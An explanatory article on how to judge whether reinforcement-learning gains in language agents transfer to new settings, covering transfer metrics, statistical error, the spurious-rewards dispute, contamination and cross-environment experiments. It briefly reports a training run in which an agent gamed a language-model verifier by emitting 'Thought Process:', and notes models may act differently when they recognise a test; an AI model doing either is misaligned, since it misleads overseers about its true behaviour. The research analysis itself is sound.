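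| Measure | Formula | Bug-fixing agent | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw held-out score | O₁ | 26% | What the starting model could already do |
| Held-in gain | I₁ − I₀ | 40 points | Whether any of it carries over |
| Held-out gain | O₁ − O₀ | 8 points | How much there was to gain |
| Ratio of gains | (O₁ − O₀) / (I₁ − I₀) | 0.2 | Differences in what the two regimes allow |
| Share of attainable gain | (O₁ − O₀) / (O* − O₀) | 0.67 | Whether O* is really the limit |
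| Worst regime's score | lowest O₁ across regimes | needs several regimes | How much of the result is bad luck |
| Effective robustness | O₁ − β(I₁) | +2 points, if β(60%) is 24% | Shortcuts that most agents share |

### Gains and what to compare them with

The raw score matters most to a customer who has that codebase, but the agent already scored 18 of the 26 points before training. The held-out gain is the remaining 8 points, and Xi and colleagues report their language agents' results as gains of this kind.

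The agent gained 8 points in the new codebase, which is a low ratio of gains (one-fifth) but a fairly high share of attainable gain (two-thirds), because training in the new codebase itself would have added only 12 points. The low ratio therefore largely reflects how little this kind of training can add in that codebase.

Neither figure rules out a shortcut, because neither shows how the agent earned its points. For example, the agent may have gained 32 of its 40 points in the training codebases by following file names, and the other 8 by making better repairs, which carried over.

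The denominator of each measure is also unreliable, because the 30% comes from one training run that perhaps had few bugs to learn from. If another run reached 34%, the agent's share would fall to 50%, and at 28% it would rise to 80%.

The ratio of gains becomes unstable when the held-in gain is small. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a ratio of this kind, the Transferability Index, for models trained on mathematics. The index is the average gain on benchmarks for other tasks divided by the average gain on mathematics benchmarks, with each gain expressed as a fraction of the starting score. On other reasoning tasks, the index was 79.6% for a model trained by reinforcement learning and 741.5% for one trained to imitate short worked solutions.

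The ninefold difference between the ratios is a misleading measure of how well the two models transferred. The second model's average mathematics score rose only from 27.7% to 32.3%, which made the denominator small, and nearly all of the numerator came from one planning benchmark, where its score rose from 10.7% to 69.3%. It did worse than before training on two of the other three benchmarks, while the model trained by reinforcement learning improved on all four.

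### The Oracle Performance Gap

A comparison with training on the target can also test the benchmark instead of the agent. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, train one copy of a model on a benchmark's training set and another, the "oracle", on the test questions themselves. Both then take the test. If P_train and P_oracle are their scores, the *Oracle Performance Gap* is

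OPG = (P_oracle − P_train) / P_oracle.

One study used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on three mathematics benchmarks and on HeadQA, a set of medical exam questions. The gaps ranged from −0.77% to 1.07%, so training on the test questions gave almost no advantage.

A benchmark with no gap is uninformative about generalisation. If a model learns nothing from the test questions that it could not learn from the training questions, a high score could come from either a general method or patterns common to both sets. The benchmark also cannot reveal the advantage of a better training method. Testing on fresh tasks from the same regime has this weakness, and the gap quantifies it.

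However, a small gap may have other causes. On MATH, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 62.2% before training and 64.6% after training on either set, so there was little gain to transfer. The HeadQA result is more convincing because the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 52.2% to 75.2% when trained on the training set and to 75.6% when trained on the test set.

Dividing by the whole score also makes gaps look small. On GSM8K, the 3-billion-parameter model gained 4.0 points from the training set and 5.0 from the test set, so it missed about a fifth of the attainable gain, but its gap was only 1.07%. The bug-fixing agent missed a third of the attainable gain, but its gap is only (30 − 26) / 30, or 13%.

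Chen and colleagues contrast these results with supervised fine-tuning, where the gaps ranged from 4.66% to 36.04%. The contrast is weaker than it looks because supervised fine-tuning sometimes lowered scores. The 3-billion-parameter model scored only 40% on MATH after fine-tuning on the test questions, far below its score before fine-tuning.

Averages can also hide a gap. Chen and colleagues sorted MATH problems into five levels of difficulty and trained a separate 7-billion-parameter model on each level. Averaged across all levels, the models scored between 78.6% and 80.1%. But on the hardest level, the model trained on that level scored 64%, while the model trained on the easiest level scored 52%, the same as the untrained model.

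Some of that difference is probably memorisation, because the first model was answering problems it had trained on. On new problems from the hardest level, similarly trained models scored 52.5% and 50%. The 3-billion-parameter models still differed clearly on these problems, scoring 47.5% and 32.5%.

### The worst regime and effective robustness

An average over regimes can hide one where training reduced performance. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues trained on 2,000 closely related problems and tested on five sets that were progressively less similar to them. The 7-billion-parameter model had a mean gain of 3.5 points, but it gained 7.25 on the most similar set and lost 2.5 on the least similar.

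Reporting the worst regime's score avoids this, but the minimum of several noisy measurements is biased downwards. If an agent's true score is 26% in each of five codebases and each measurement has a standard error of 4 points, the lowest of the five scores will average about 21%. With twenty codebases, the lowest will average between 18% and 19%. Two agents' worst scores are therefore comparable only if both agents were tested on the same regimes, with enough tasks in each.

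Effective robustness deals with a different problem, which is that agents with high scores in training tend to score higher elsewhere as well. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, illustrate it with two models. One drops from 80% on ordinary images to 75% on shifted ones, and the other from 90% to 76%. The second has the higher score on the shifted images, but most of its lead has disappeared. To separate the two effects, they define

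ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ and acc₂ are model f's accuracies on the ordinary and shifted data, and β(x) is the shifted accuracy that one would expect from an ordinary model with accuracy x. They estimated β from standard image classifiers, none of which learned by reinforcement. For the bug-fixing agent, developers would need a collection of earlier agents. If those with 60% in training typically score 24% in the new codebase, the agent's effective robustness is 2 points.

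A model's effective robustness can rise while its accuracy falls on both the original and the held-out data. Models trained on deliberately distorted images averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness on one set of video frames, but those with the ResNet-50 design lost an average of 8.5 points of accuracy on the frames. Taori and colleagues therefore also report the change in acc₂, which is the same quantity as the held-out gain.

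A more serious limitation is that effective robustness can miss a shortcut that the earlier agents share. If they all relied on file names, a new agent that also relied on them would score exactly what β predicts, and its effective robustness would be zero. The measure also needs a stable relation between the two scores, which *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) did not find for every shift.

### Why the regime is the unit of evidence

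Suppose the developers test the agent on 200 bugs in each of five codebases and find gains of 20, 12, 6, 2 and 0 points, for a mean of 8. The precision of that mean depends on whether they treat each bug or each codebase as an independent sample.

Each bug scores +1 if only the trained agent fixes it, −1 if only the starting model does, and 0 otherwise. If these scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the 1,000 bugs are independent, the standard error is 0.5/√1000, or 1.6 percentage points, and the 95% interval for the mean gain runs from about 5 to 11 points. This interval indicates only whether the gain would persist on more bugs from the same five codebases.

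To say anything about a sixth codebase, the developers have to treat the five gains as their data. These have a standard deviation of 8.1 points, so the interval is

8 ± 2.78 × 8.1/√5,

or about −2 to 18. The average gain across codebases of this kind could be zero. (The multiplier 2.78 is the correct one for five observations. The familiar 1.96 is for large samples, and would give an interval of about 1 to 15, which wrongly excludes zero.)

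More bugs from each codebase would hardly help, because even with unlimited bugs, the differences between codebases would leave an interval of about −1 to 17. Adding two codebases would be enough to exclude zero if the overall mean and spread stayed the same.

The usual way to express this loss of information is the *design effect*, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, takes from survey research:

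DEFF = 1 + ρ(n − 1).

Here n is the number of tasks per group, and ρ is now the correlation between results in the same group. In the example, a correlation of just over 0.02 makes the variance about five times as large, so the 1,000 bugs provide only as much information as about 190 independent ones.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for such correlations. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered error was 1.34 points and the ordinary one 0.44. However, this correction needs many groups, and *GYROval* gives about 50 as the usual minimum. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found in simulations that clustered intervals were also unreliable in small samples, and recommends Bayesian methods. With five codebases, the interval based on the five gains is a reasonable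 and simpler choice, but it assumes that the codebases resemble a random sample, which they seldom do.

### Agent software tuned on some games and tested on others

*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) provides a real example. It uses ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules the player must discover. A language model plays through a *harness*, a program that controls what the model sees and remembers and which tools it can use. In the study, models wrote their own harnesses, received records of play from five development games, and could revise the code twice. The study trained no model weights, so this was not reinforcement learning, but the measurement problem is the same.

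Across 27 harnesses, the two revisions raised the average score, on a scale of 0 to 100, by 8.42 points on the five development games and by 2.80 on twenty held-out games. The ratio of gains is 0.33. Lehmann and Vahdati instead subtract the held-out gain from the development gain and call the result, 5.62 points, the *harness adaptation gap*. Its 95% interval runs from 1.78 to 9.77, so the revisions probably helped more on the development games. But the gap depends heavily on which development games are included, since leaving one of the five out of the average reduces it to 3.02.

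The interval for the held-out gain runs from −1.44 to 7.35, so the revisions may have helped on new games by a useful amount or not at all.

That interval accounts for variation among the 27 harnesses but treats the twenty games as fixed. Each game has its own rules, so each game is a regime here, and average changes ranged from a loss of 15.03 points in one game to a gain of 20.44 in another. An interval calculated from the twenty per-game changes runs from about −0.7 to 6.3. An interval that accounted for both kinds of variation would be wider than either.

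The study also shows how unreliable a worst-regime score can be. Lehmann and Vahdati ran one unchanged harness ten times. The standard deviation across runs was 4 points for the average over the twenty games, but nearly 19 points for a typical single game.

### Measuring decisions instead of outcomes

An agent may start working differently while its score barely changes. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, for example, measuring tool choice revealed a habit of needless searching that was barely visible in the accuracy scores.

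A similar measure for the bug-fixing agent uses pairs of reports on the same bug:

F = P(edits file X | report wrongly names X) − P(edits file X | report names no file).

Suppose the agent edits the wrong file in 62% of cases when the report names that file and in 4% when the report doesn't, so F is 58 points. If F is 25 points for the starting model, training added 33 points. Without measuring F for the starting model, the developers might attribute all 58 points to training.

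Chen and colleagues used altered problems to test which rule a model applies. One problem defines speed as time divided by distance, then asks for the speed of a car that travels 120 km in 2 hours. A model that answers 60 has used the ordinary formula instead of the stated one. The trained 7-billion-parameter model got 74.8% of ordinary problems right but 41.2% of the altered ones. The comparison covers only trained models, so it does not show that reinforcement learning caused them to ignore stated rules.

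In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared a model before and after reinforcement learning. They collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions from each version, and had a language model group the answers by solution method. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. In one programming problem, the starting model used three methods, while the trained model used the same binary search method all 16 times.

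Using fewer methods is not in itself a shortcut, since the remaining method may be the best one, but it leaves the agent with fewer alternatives where that method fails. Training also added some methods to those observed: 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that appeared in none of the starting model's 16 answers to the same question, though a larger sample from the starting model might have included it.

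Measures of decisions are only as reliable as the labels they use. Lehmann and Vahdati had a language model classify each revision of a harness twice, without seeing the resulting scores. The two passes agreed almost perfectly on how broad a change was (a kappa of 0.96, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but poorly on how specifically the reviser had diagnosed the problem (0.35). Which file an agent edited is recorded directly, so it doesn't require this kind of judgement.

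## Other reasons why transfer succeeds or fails

An agent that gains 40 points in its training codebases and 8 in a new one may have learned a shortcut, but the gap can have other causes. The new codebase may require a different format or have a stricter checker, which would lower the score of even an agent that reasons well. An agent can also do well in a new regime because it memorized the answers or had the skill before training. Most of these confounds have a control, which is a further measurement whose result depends on whether the confound is present.

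### Failure without a shortcut

An agent used to submitting whole files may fail where the tools accept only line-by-line patches, even if it finds every fault. Small changes of format can matter too. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested two Qwen2.5 base models on the same mathematics problems with and without the official chat template, the standard text that separates a user's message from the model's reply. Adding the template lowered their scores substantially. An agent may also depend on something its old interface displayed, such as a list of available actions, though this explanation for some failures in cross-environment tests is disputed. An adapter, a small program that translates between the two interfaces, can control for these differences. Counting malformed commands separately from wrong repairs takes less work and gives a first indication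 of whether the interface is causing the failures.

Harder tasks lower scores even when the agent's method still applies. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete 77% of five-step tasks (0.95⁵) and 60% of ten-step tasks (0.95¹⁰), with no change in how it reasons. Comparing tasks of similar length controls for this, as do the easier tasks and the copy trained in the target regime described earlier.

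Very low scores cause a different problem, the *floor effect*. If the starting model solves 3% of the tasks in the new codebase, training cannot lower its score by more than 3 points, however much damage it does. A floor can also hide differences in ability. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of the language model OLMo, saved at different points in its original training. Both solved 3.5% of a set of arithmetic problems, but after the same reinforcement learning with correct rewards, the best run from one version reached 8.5% and the best from the other reached 55%. A pilot run with the starting model will show whether scores are too low, and easier tasks or partial credit can raise them.

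Forgetting can also lower a score. If the bug-fixing agent solved 18% of the new codebase's tasks before training and 12% afterwards, it may have forgotten how to read that codebase's language, or it may still have that skill but open the named file out of habit instead of using it. Testing the skill before and after training, on tasks that don't contain the cue, can help distinguish the two.

Forgetting seems to be a smaller problem in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that reinforcement learning preserved earlier abilities significantly better when both methods did about equally well on the new task. Forgetting depended on how far the model's distribution of answers on the new task had moved from the starting model's, measured by KL divergence. Reinforcement learning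 adjusts the model's own answers, so it tends to find a solution close to the starting model. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a similar difference between the methods across several datasets and model families, and *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) suggests that imitating a teacher's style contributes to this difference.

More recently, *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) has challenged the size of the difference, finding that supervised fine-tuning causes far less forgetting than earlier work reported. It also finds that choosing settings only for their gain on the new task can cause severe forgetting. The reinforcement learning results do not rule out forgetting in any particular agent, so developers still need to test for it.

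An agent may also fail because it lacks background knowledge. Suppose the new codebase uses a build tool that the company wrote and documented only on an internal site. An agent that traces faults perfectly may still be unable to run the program. The obvious control is to give the agent the documentation, though an agent that still fails may have had trouble using it.

Finally, the new regime may give stricter or sparser feedback. A strict checker rejects correct work. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. Changing only how the final answer is extracted can shift scores on MATH by up to 10 points. Rescoring the same outputs with a second checker, or by hand, removes this confound without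 rerunning the agent.

Sparse feedback gives the agent less to work with, as when a test suite prints only "failed" instead of naming the line. It can also spoil the comparison with a copy trained in the new regime. Wu and colleagues tried to train models on arithmetic whose answers had many decimal places, and a reward for exact answers came so rarely that training was unstable. They replaced it with

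r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1),

where a is the model's answer, b is the correct one and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the correct answer is 100, an answer of 100.5 earns about 0.75. With the exact-match reward, a copy trained in the target regime might have learned almost nothing, and a developer might have concluded that there was little to learn.

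### Success without general reasoning

Transfer can succeed because the agent relies on a shortcut whose cue is present in both regimes, and that cue may be in the verifier. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which the verifier, a language model, tended to accept any response that opened like reasoning. By the end, 94% of the agent's outputs had become the words "Thought Process:". Testing the agent on new questions with the same verifier would not have exposed the problem, but checking the answers independently would have.

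Developers can also make transfer look successful by choosing checkpoints or settings by their held-out score. Suppose ten saved versions of an agent all have a true score of 26% in the new codebase, and each measurement has a standard error of 3 points. The highest of the ten measured scores will be about 31% on average. This bias grows when training runs differ widely. In one experiment, Mao and colleagues trained 16 copies of a model that started at 13.5%. The best copy reached 80%, but the mean gain was only 4.5 points. Developers can remove the bias by reporting every run and testing the chosen version once in a regime they didn't use to choose it.

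A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently from how it would in use. A good held-out score is then only weak evidence of how the model ordinarily behaves.

The remaining confounds are contamination, skills the starting model already had, and training that only teaches the output format. All three are involved in a dispute over a surprising 2025 result that random rewards can improve a model's mathematics.

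### Random rewards that raised scores

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, and changed only the reward between runs. It tested the trained models on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems on which the original model scored 49.4%.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The starting model's most common answer | 27.1 |
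| A specific wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (a coin toss) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The paper also reports gains on AMC, another benchmark, but the figures for the last three rewards are identical to those for MATH-500, which is probably a copying error. On AIME 2024, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct ones 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the training data of all the models tested, correct rewards had a clear advantage and the others changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. That test has only 30 questions, so 4.5 points is less than two questions.

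The effect depended on the model. Random and incorrect rewards nearly always failed to help Llama and OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse. Shao and colleagues traced much of the difference to a habit they call *code reasoning*, in which the model writes Python as part of its solution although it cannot run the code. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its answers before training, and got 60.9% of those right. The paper gives its accuracy on the other answers as 28.0% in one place and 35.0% in another. Only the first fits the overall score, since

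0.65 × 60.9 + 0.35 × 28.0 = 49.4.

Random rewards raised the frequency of code reasoning to 95.6%. Across the different rewards, an average of 58% of the improvement came from questions where the model switched from ordinary language to code. Making the untrained model begin its answer with a sentence about using Python raised its score to 64.4%.

Shao and colleagues propose that random rewards strengthen a model's existing habits because of *clipping*, a rule that limits how much an update can change the probability of each token (a word or part of a word). The rewards themselves should push towards and away from any answer equally often, because GRPO compares each one with the group's average. With a typical limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise only to 0.6 before clipping takes effect. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach.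 Clipping therefore restrains increases in unlikely tokens more than in very likely ones, which strengthens the model's existing habits. When the researchers removed clipping, random rewards produced no robust improvement, though individual runs varied considerably.

In the original version, Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism open and suggested that training was bringing out useful reasoning learned earlier. In their February 2026 abstract, they attribute the effect to clipping and warn that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

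### Memorised benchmarks

Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen had already seen the MATH-500 test problems. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer in 53.6%. For Llama 3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%.

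This is strong evidence of contamination, and it suggests how contamination and format can combine. Without the chat template, Qwen answered more MATH-500 problems correctly from 60% of the text than it did in Shao and colleagues' initial test, which used the full text and Qwen's default prompt. Some of the knowledge was already in the model, but the default prompt did not elicit it. Public code repositories and historical market prices can leak into training data in the same way.

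To see whether random rewards would work without contamination, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on 700 five-step problems and 700 ten-step problems, and tested it on 300 more of each. With correct rewards (the graded kind described earlier), the model improved steadily and eventually did better than the starting model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards gave unstable and at most marginal gains, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse.

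Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, not mathematical ability, explains the gains from random rewards on MATH-500. Their case for contamination is more convincing than their case against mathematical ability. Their arithmetic problems are new, but they also differ from MATH-500 in requiring long calculations, having answers with many decimals, and using a graded correct reward. They attribute the gains to clipping, which favours tokens the model is already confident about, but a model can be confident because it knows the method as well as because it remembers the answer.

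### What later work found

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorisation inside the trained Qwen model. On MATH-500, training with incorrect rewards made the model more confident of the correct answers but worse at predicting the text as a whole. This combination did not occur in Llama. They found layers that seemed to trigger the recall of answers, and adjusting those layers strengthened or weakened the effect. However, they classified a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes part of what they wanted to show. They also chose MinervaMath as a contaminated benchmark because its scores had changed so much, although Wu and colleagues found that Qwen could complete only 0.37% of its problems when given the first 60% of the text.

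*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) disputes both clipping and contamination as explanations for gains from random rewards. In its runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, random rewards often helped when clipping was off and sometimes hurt when it was on. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. A Llama model trained on a stronger reasoning model's outputs also improved, but a smaller and possibly contaminated Qwen model did not show a similar gain. So contamination was not sufficient for a large gain. It may still have been necessary, because the paper acknowledges contamination in both the Llama model's base and the stronger model.

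Mao and colleagues provide better evidence on that point, using newly generated arithmetic word problems. One version of OLMo-2, saved soon after its developers began training it on more specialised data, gained an average of 26.8 points from random rewards. It started at 13.5%, and four of its eight runs ended between 59% and 77.5%. Memorised answers cannot explain this, though familiarity with the type of problem might. But across twelve versions from the same stage of training, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points for only three.

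A further experiment replaced the training questions with meaningless strings of tokens. When the instruction to solve a mathematics problem was kept, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without it, no run exceeded 23%. Training apparently made an existing ability easier to use, since neither the questions nor the rewards contained any mathematics to learn.

The learning algorithm also matters. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that under random rewards, scores stayed flat with two simpler methods, RLOO and REBEL, but could rise or fall considerably with PPO and GRPO.

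Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reviewed seven papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most had reported much lower scores for their starting models than standard evaluations give. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model did when properly tested. Better prompts, worked examples in the prompt and more careful answer extraction might therefore have produced the same gains without training.

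Prompting does account for much of the gain in this case. A follow-up post, the Spurious Rewards team's *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports that adding meaningless Latin-like placeholder text to the prompt raised the untrained model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points. The apparent effect of training depends heavily on which starting score one uses:

| Prompt for the starting model | Its score | Apparent gain from random rewards | Apparent gain from correct rewards |
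|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4% | 21.4 | 29.1 |
| Opening sentence about Python | 64.4% | 6.4 | 14.1 |
| Placeholder text | 68.8% | 2.0 | 9.7 |

The comparison in the lower rows is somewhat biased against training, because the trained model might also improve with a better prompt and because the researchers chose the placeholder text by its test score. A fair comparison would use separate problems to choose a prompt for each model. Even so, it looks like a user could have gotten most of the gain from random rewards by changing only the prompt.

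### What this means for claims about reasoning

Shao and colleagues trained models on one collection of problems and tested them on others, and the gains from random rewards appeared on several of these. A gain on new tasks therefore does not show that the reward taught the model anything. An ability the model acquired before reinforcement learning may work in many regimes, and training that makes this ability easier to use will improve performance in all of them.

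"The agent reasons generally" and "training taught it to" are separate claims, and a transfer test bears mainly on the first. Writing out a calculation in code may be a perfectly general method, even if training only made it more frequent. To support the second claim, developers need to show that the information in the reward mattered. The lay summary of *Spurious Rewards* recommends random or otherwise uninformative rewards as a control. The quantity of interest is then

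gain with correct rewards − gain with random rewards,

which is 29.1 − 21.4 = 7.7 points for Qwen on MATH-500. This is not a clean measure of new reasoning, because correct rewards may also teach a shortcut, and the two kinds of training may improve the score in different ways. Given how much random-reward runs vary, both gains should be averages over several runs.

Reinforcement learning may still do more than bring out old abilities, since correct rewards clearly outperformed random ones on Wu and colleagues' new arithmetic problems. But *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) links its success to whether the starting model already produces the desired behaviour often enough for the reward to reinforce it. Nearly all the evidence in this dispute comes from mathematics and from models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters,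 so the size of the effect in a large agent trained on long tasks is unknown.

### How to read a transfer result

The cheapest controls should come first, because they can make the expensive ones unnecessary.

1. **Check the scoring.** Rescore a sample of the recorded outputs by hand and count malformed actions. If the checker rejected many correct answers, a failure may be partly an artefact, and if it accepted wrong ones, so may a success. If the scores hold up, every explanation of how the agent earned them remains open.

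2. **Run the starting model in both regimes.** Use a prompt chosen on separate tasks. If the gain disappears, training probably taught the format or brought out a skill that was easy to reach by other means. If both scores are near zero, find easier tasks before drawing any conclusion. A score below the starting model's points to forgetting or a shortcut. A gain that survives may still come from contamination.

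3. **Use tasks written after the model's training data ended.** Also check whether the model can complete old tasks from a fragment. If the gain exists only on old tasks, memorisation is likely, provided the new ones are no harder. If it persists, a shared cue and an existing skill remain possible.

4. **After a failure, remove the other obstacles one at a time.** Supply an adapter, documentation, easier tasks or fuller feedback, and compare the agent with a copy trained in the new regime. Recovery identifies an obstacle but does not rule out a shortcut as well. If the agent still fails, test the skills it had before training. Their loss would suggest forgetting, while a shortcut becomes more likely if they are intact.

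5. **Break the suspected cue and keep everything else the same.** A large drop is good evidence that the agent relied on it. If the score holds, the agent may still rely on another cue.

6. **Train several copies with random rewards.** This is necessary only for a claim that the reward taught the agent something. If they gain as much as the agent did, the claim fails. If they gain less, the information in the reward mattered, but it may have taught a cue that both regimes share.

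7. **Test the final agent once in another untouched regime.** If the result does not repeat, the developers may have selected a lucky version, or the first regime may have been unusual. If it does repeat, the evidence covers one more regime, and the agent's behaviour in the rest of the class is still a matter of inference.

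## Experiments that train a language agent in one environment and test it in another

Several research groups have trained a language agent by reinforcement learning in one environment, such as a web shop, and tested it in another, such as a simulated household. Their results range from large drops in performance to consistent gains. The pattern of gains and drops gives some idea of what the agent learned in training, but a drop does not by itself indicate a shortcut.

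### Five environments

Xi and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in one of five environments at a time, then tested each trained model in all five. In WebShop, the agent buys a product that fits a description, and in SearchQA it answers questions using a search engine. TextCraft is a crafting game modelled on Minecraft, ALFWorld is a simulated household, and BabyAI is a grid where the agent finds and handles objects.

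Training greatly improved scores in the environment where it took place. In ALFWorld, for example, the 3-billion-parameter model's score rose from 13.2% to 91.8%. Held-in gains averaged 50.7 points for this model and 41.5 for the 7-billion-parameter one, but held-out gains averaged only 3.3 and 3.4. The table shows the larger model's score changes in percentage points.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
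|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.9 | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | +14.9 | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | +47.3 | +4.9 | +11.0 |
| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | +65.4 | +5.9 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | +21.8 |

Most of the held-out changes are positive, 15 of 20 for the larger model and 13 of 20 for the smaller one, but they vary so much that the average is uncertain. Treating the five training environments as the sample, as in the earlier example with five codebases, gives a 95% interval for the average of about −1.5 to 8.4 points for the larger model and −0.2 to 6.9 for the smaller one. Both intervals are rough because the same five environments also serve as the tests. *Does Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, the ICML 2026 version of the paper, calls the transfer "unstable", which fits the table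 better than the preprint's "weaker".

The best transfer was from searching to shopping, and recorded runs suggest why. The starting model often typed the whole shopping instruction into the search bar, then struggled to find the relevant details in the results. After training in SearchQA, the agent searched for the key details and picked the right product. This looks like a real skill that applies wherever there is something to search, but the same training cut the household score from 26.6% to 16.8%.

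Scores in TextCraft and BabyAI rose for both models whatever the training environment, while scores in SearchQA barely changed. Xi and colleagues point out that TextCraft and BabyAI require little background knowledge, whereas SearchQA and ALFWorld check actions strictly and give little feedback. ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens" for every invalid action. Some of the gains in TextCraft and BabyAI may therefore come from the models getting better at taking turns and issuing commands rather than planning.

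Transfer was much stronger within an environment than between environments. Training the larger model only on WebShop's easier tasks raised its score on the harder ones from 17.4% to 77.5%. But an agent that relies on a shortcut could also do well on such a test.

### Did a list of valid actions cause the worst loss?

Training in BabyAI cut the larger model's WebShop score from 28.6% to 10.3%. Of the five environments, only BabyAI shows the agent a list of valid actions at every turn. Xi and colleagues think the agent came to depend on this list, became worse at planning ahead, and could no longer choose valid actions without it. If they are right, the agent had learned a shortcut, because a rule such as "pick a promising action from the list" works only where the environment provides a list.

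The loss seems real. An agent trained first in TextCraft and then in BabyAI scored 23.0% in WebShop, compared with 38.3% after TextCraft alone. But the results for the smaller model don't fit the explanation well. BabyAI training raised that model's WebShop score from 15.3% to 28.4%, although WebShop supplies no list. ALFWorld doesn't supply one either, and there the smaller model's score fell from 13.2% to 4.5%, while the larger model's rose slightly.

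A student experiment tested the explanation by training the 3-billion-parameter model in BabyAI with and without the list, keeping everything else the same. Either way, the BabyAI score rose by about 5 points and the ALFWorld score stayed at 1.3%. The students concluded that the list was not to blame. However, a score of 1.3% is only one game in 80 and could hardly fall, so the experiment could not have detected a decline like the one Xi and colleagues reported. The BabyAI gain was also only about a fifth of theirs, and the experiment did not include WebShop.

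In a more informative part of the experiment, the students hid the list in BabyAI itself. The starting model lost 8.5 points, the agent trained with the list lost 4.8, and the agent trained without it lost 4.2. Training with the list apparently did not make the agent more dependent on it, at least in BabyAI. This is some evidence against the explanation, but it comes from one training run per condition and 50 test games.

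Another possibility is that BabyAI teaches an agent to be brief. After training on BabyAI's easier tasks, Xi and colleagues' smaller model averaged 4.2 turns instead of 10.8 and 161 tokens instead of 625. An agent used to finishing quickly might buy the first plausible product it sees. This is speculation, but the recorded runs could help settle it because they show how many products the agent examined before buying one. A better test of the list would repeat the students' comparison with the 7-billion-parameter model in WebShop, where the starting score of 28.6% leaves plenty of room for a decline.

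### When training lowers scores elsewhere

Liu and colleagues found that training an agent in one environment lowered its scores in others far more often than it raised them. They used GRPO to train Llama 3.1-8B in ALFWorld (household tasks), WebShop (online shopping), Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing a box to a target) or SciWorld (a simulated science laboratory), and tested it in the others. Training in ALFWorld cut its WebShop score from 34.4% to 15.2%, and training in WebShop cut its ALFWorld score from 25.8% to 10.8%.

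Forgetting could also explain the first of these losses. The original model could hardly do the shopping tasks, so Liu and colleagues gave it 20 steps of reinforcement learning in WebShop before the experiment began. Household training may have overwritten this newly learned skill. The size of the loss is also uncertain, because another table in the paper gives 10.8% for the same result instead of 15.2%. The household loss is harder to dismiss, since the original model already had some ability at household tasks.

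Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a second starting model, first trained to imitate recorded runs in ALFWorld, WebShop and SciWorld. Reinforcement learning then lowered the score in all twelve held-out tests, by an average of 4.4 points. The imitation training gave some protection in the environments it covered. Household training, for example, now reduced the shopping score only from 38.3% to 30.5%. Performance in Sokoban, which was not among the recorded environments, became more vulnerable. Shopping training cut the Sokoban score from 14.1% to 9.0%, whereas it had barely changed the first starting model's score, from 12.5% to 12.8%.

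Two changes to the training seemed to help. The first was to add irrelevant detail to what the agent observed in about half of the episodes, such as a monitor in the household that displayed a shopping page. The task and the reward stayed the same. With this addition, household training left the shopping score of the first starting model at 23.8% instead of 15.2%. The combined score in the held-out environments rose in all six comparisons, by between 6% and 33%. (The paper's own summary gives larger increases for three of them, but the success rates it prints do not produce those figures.)

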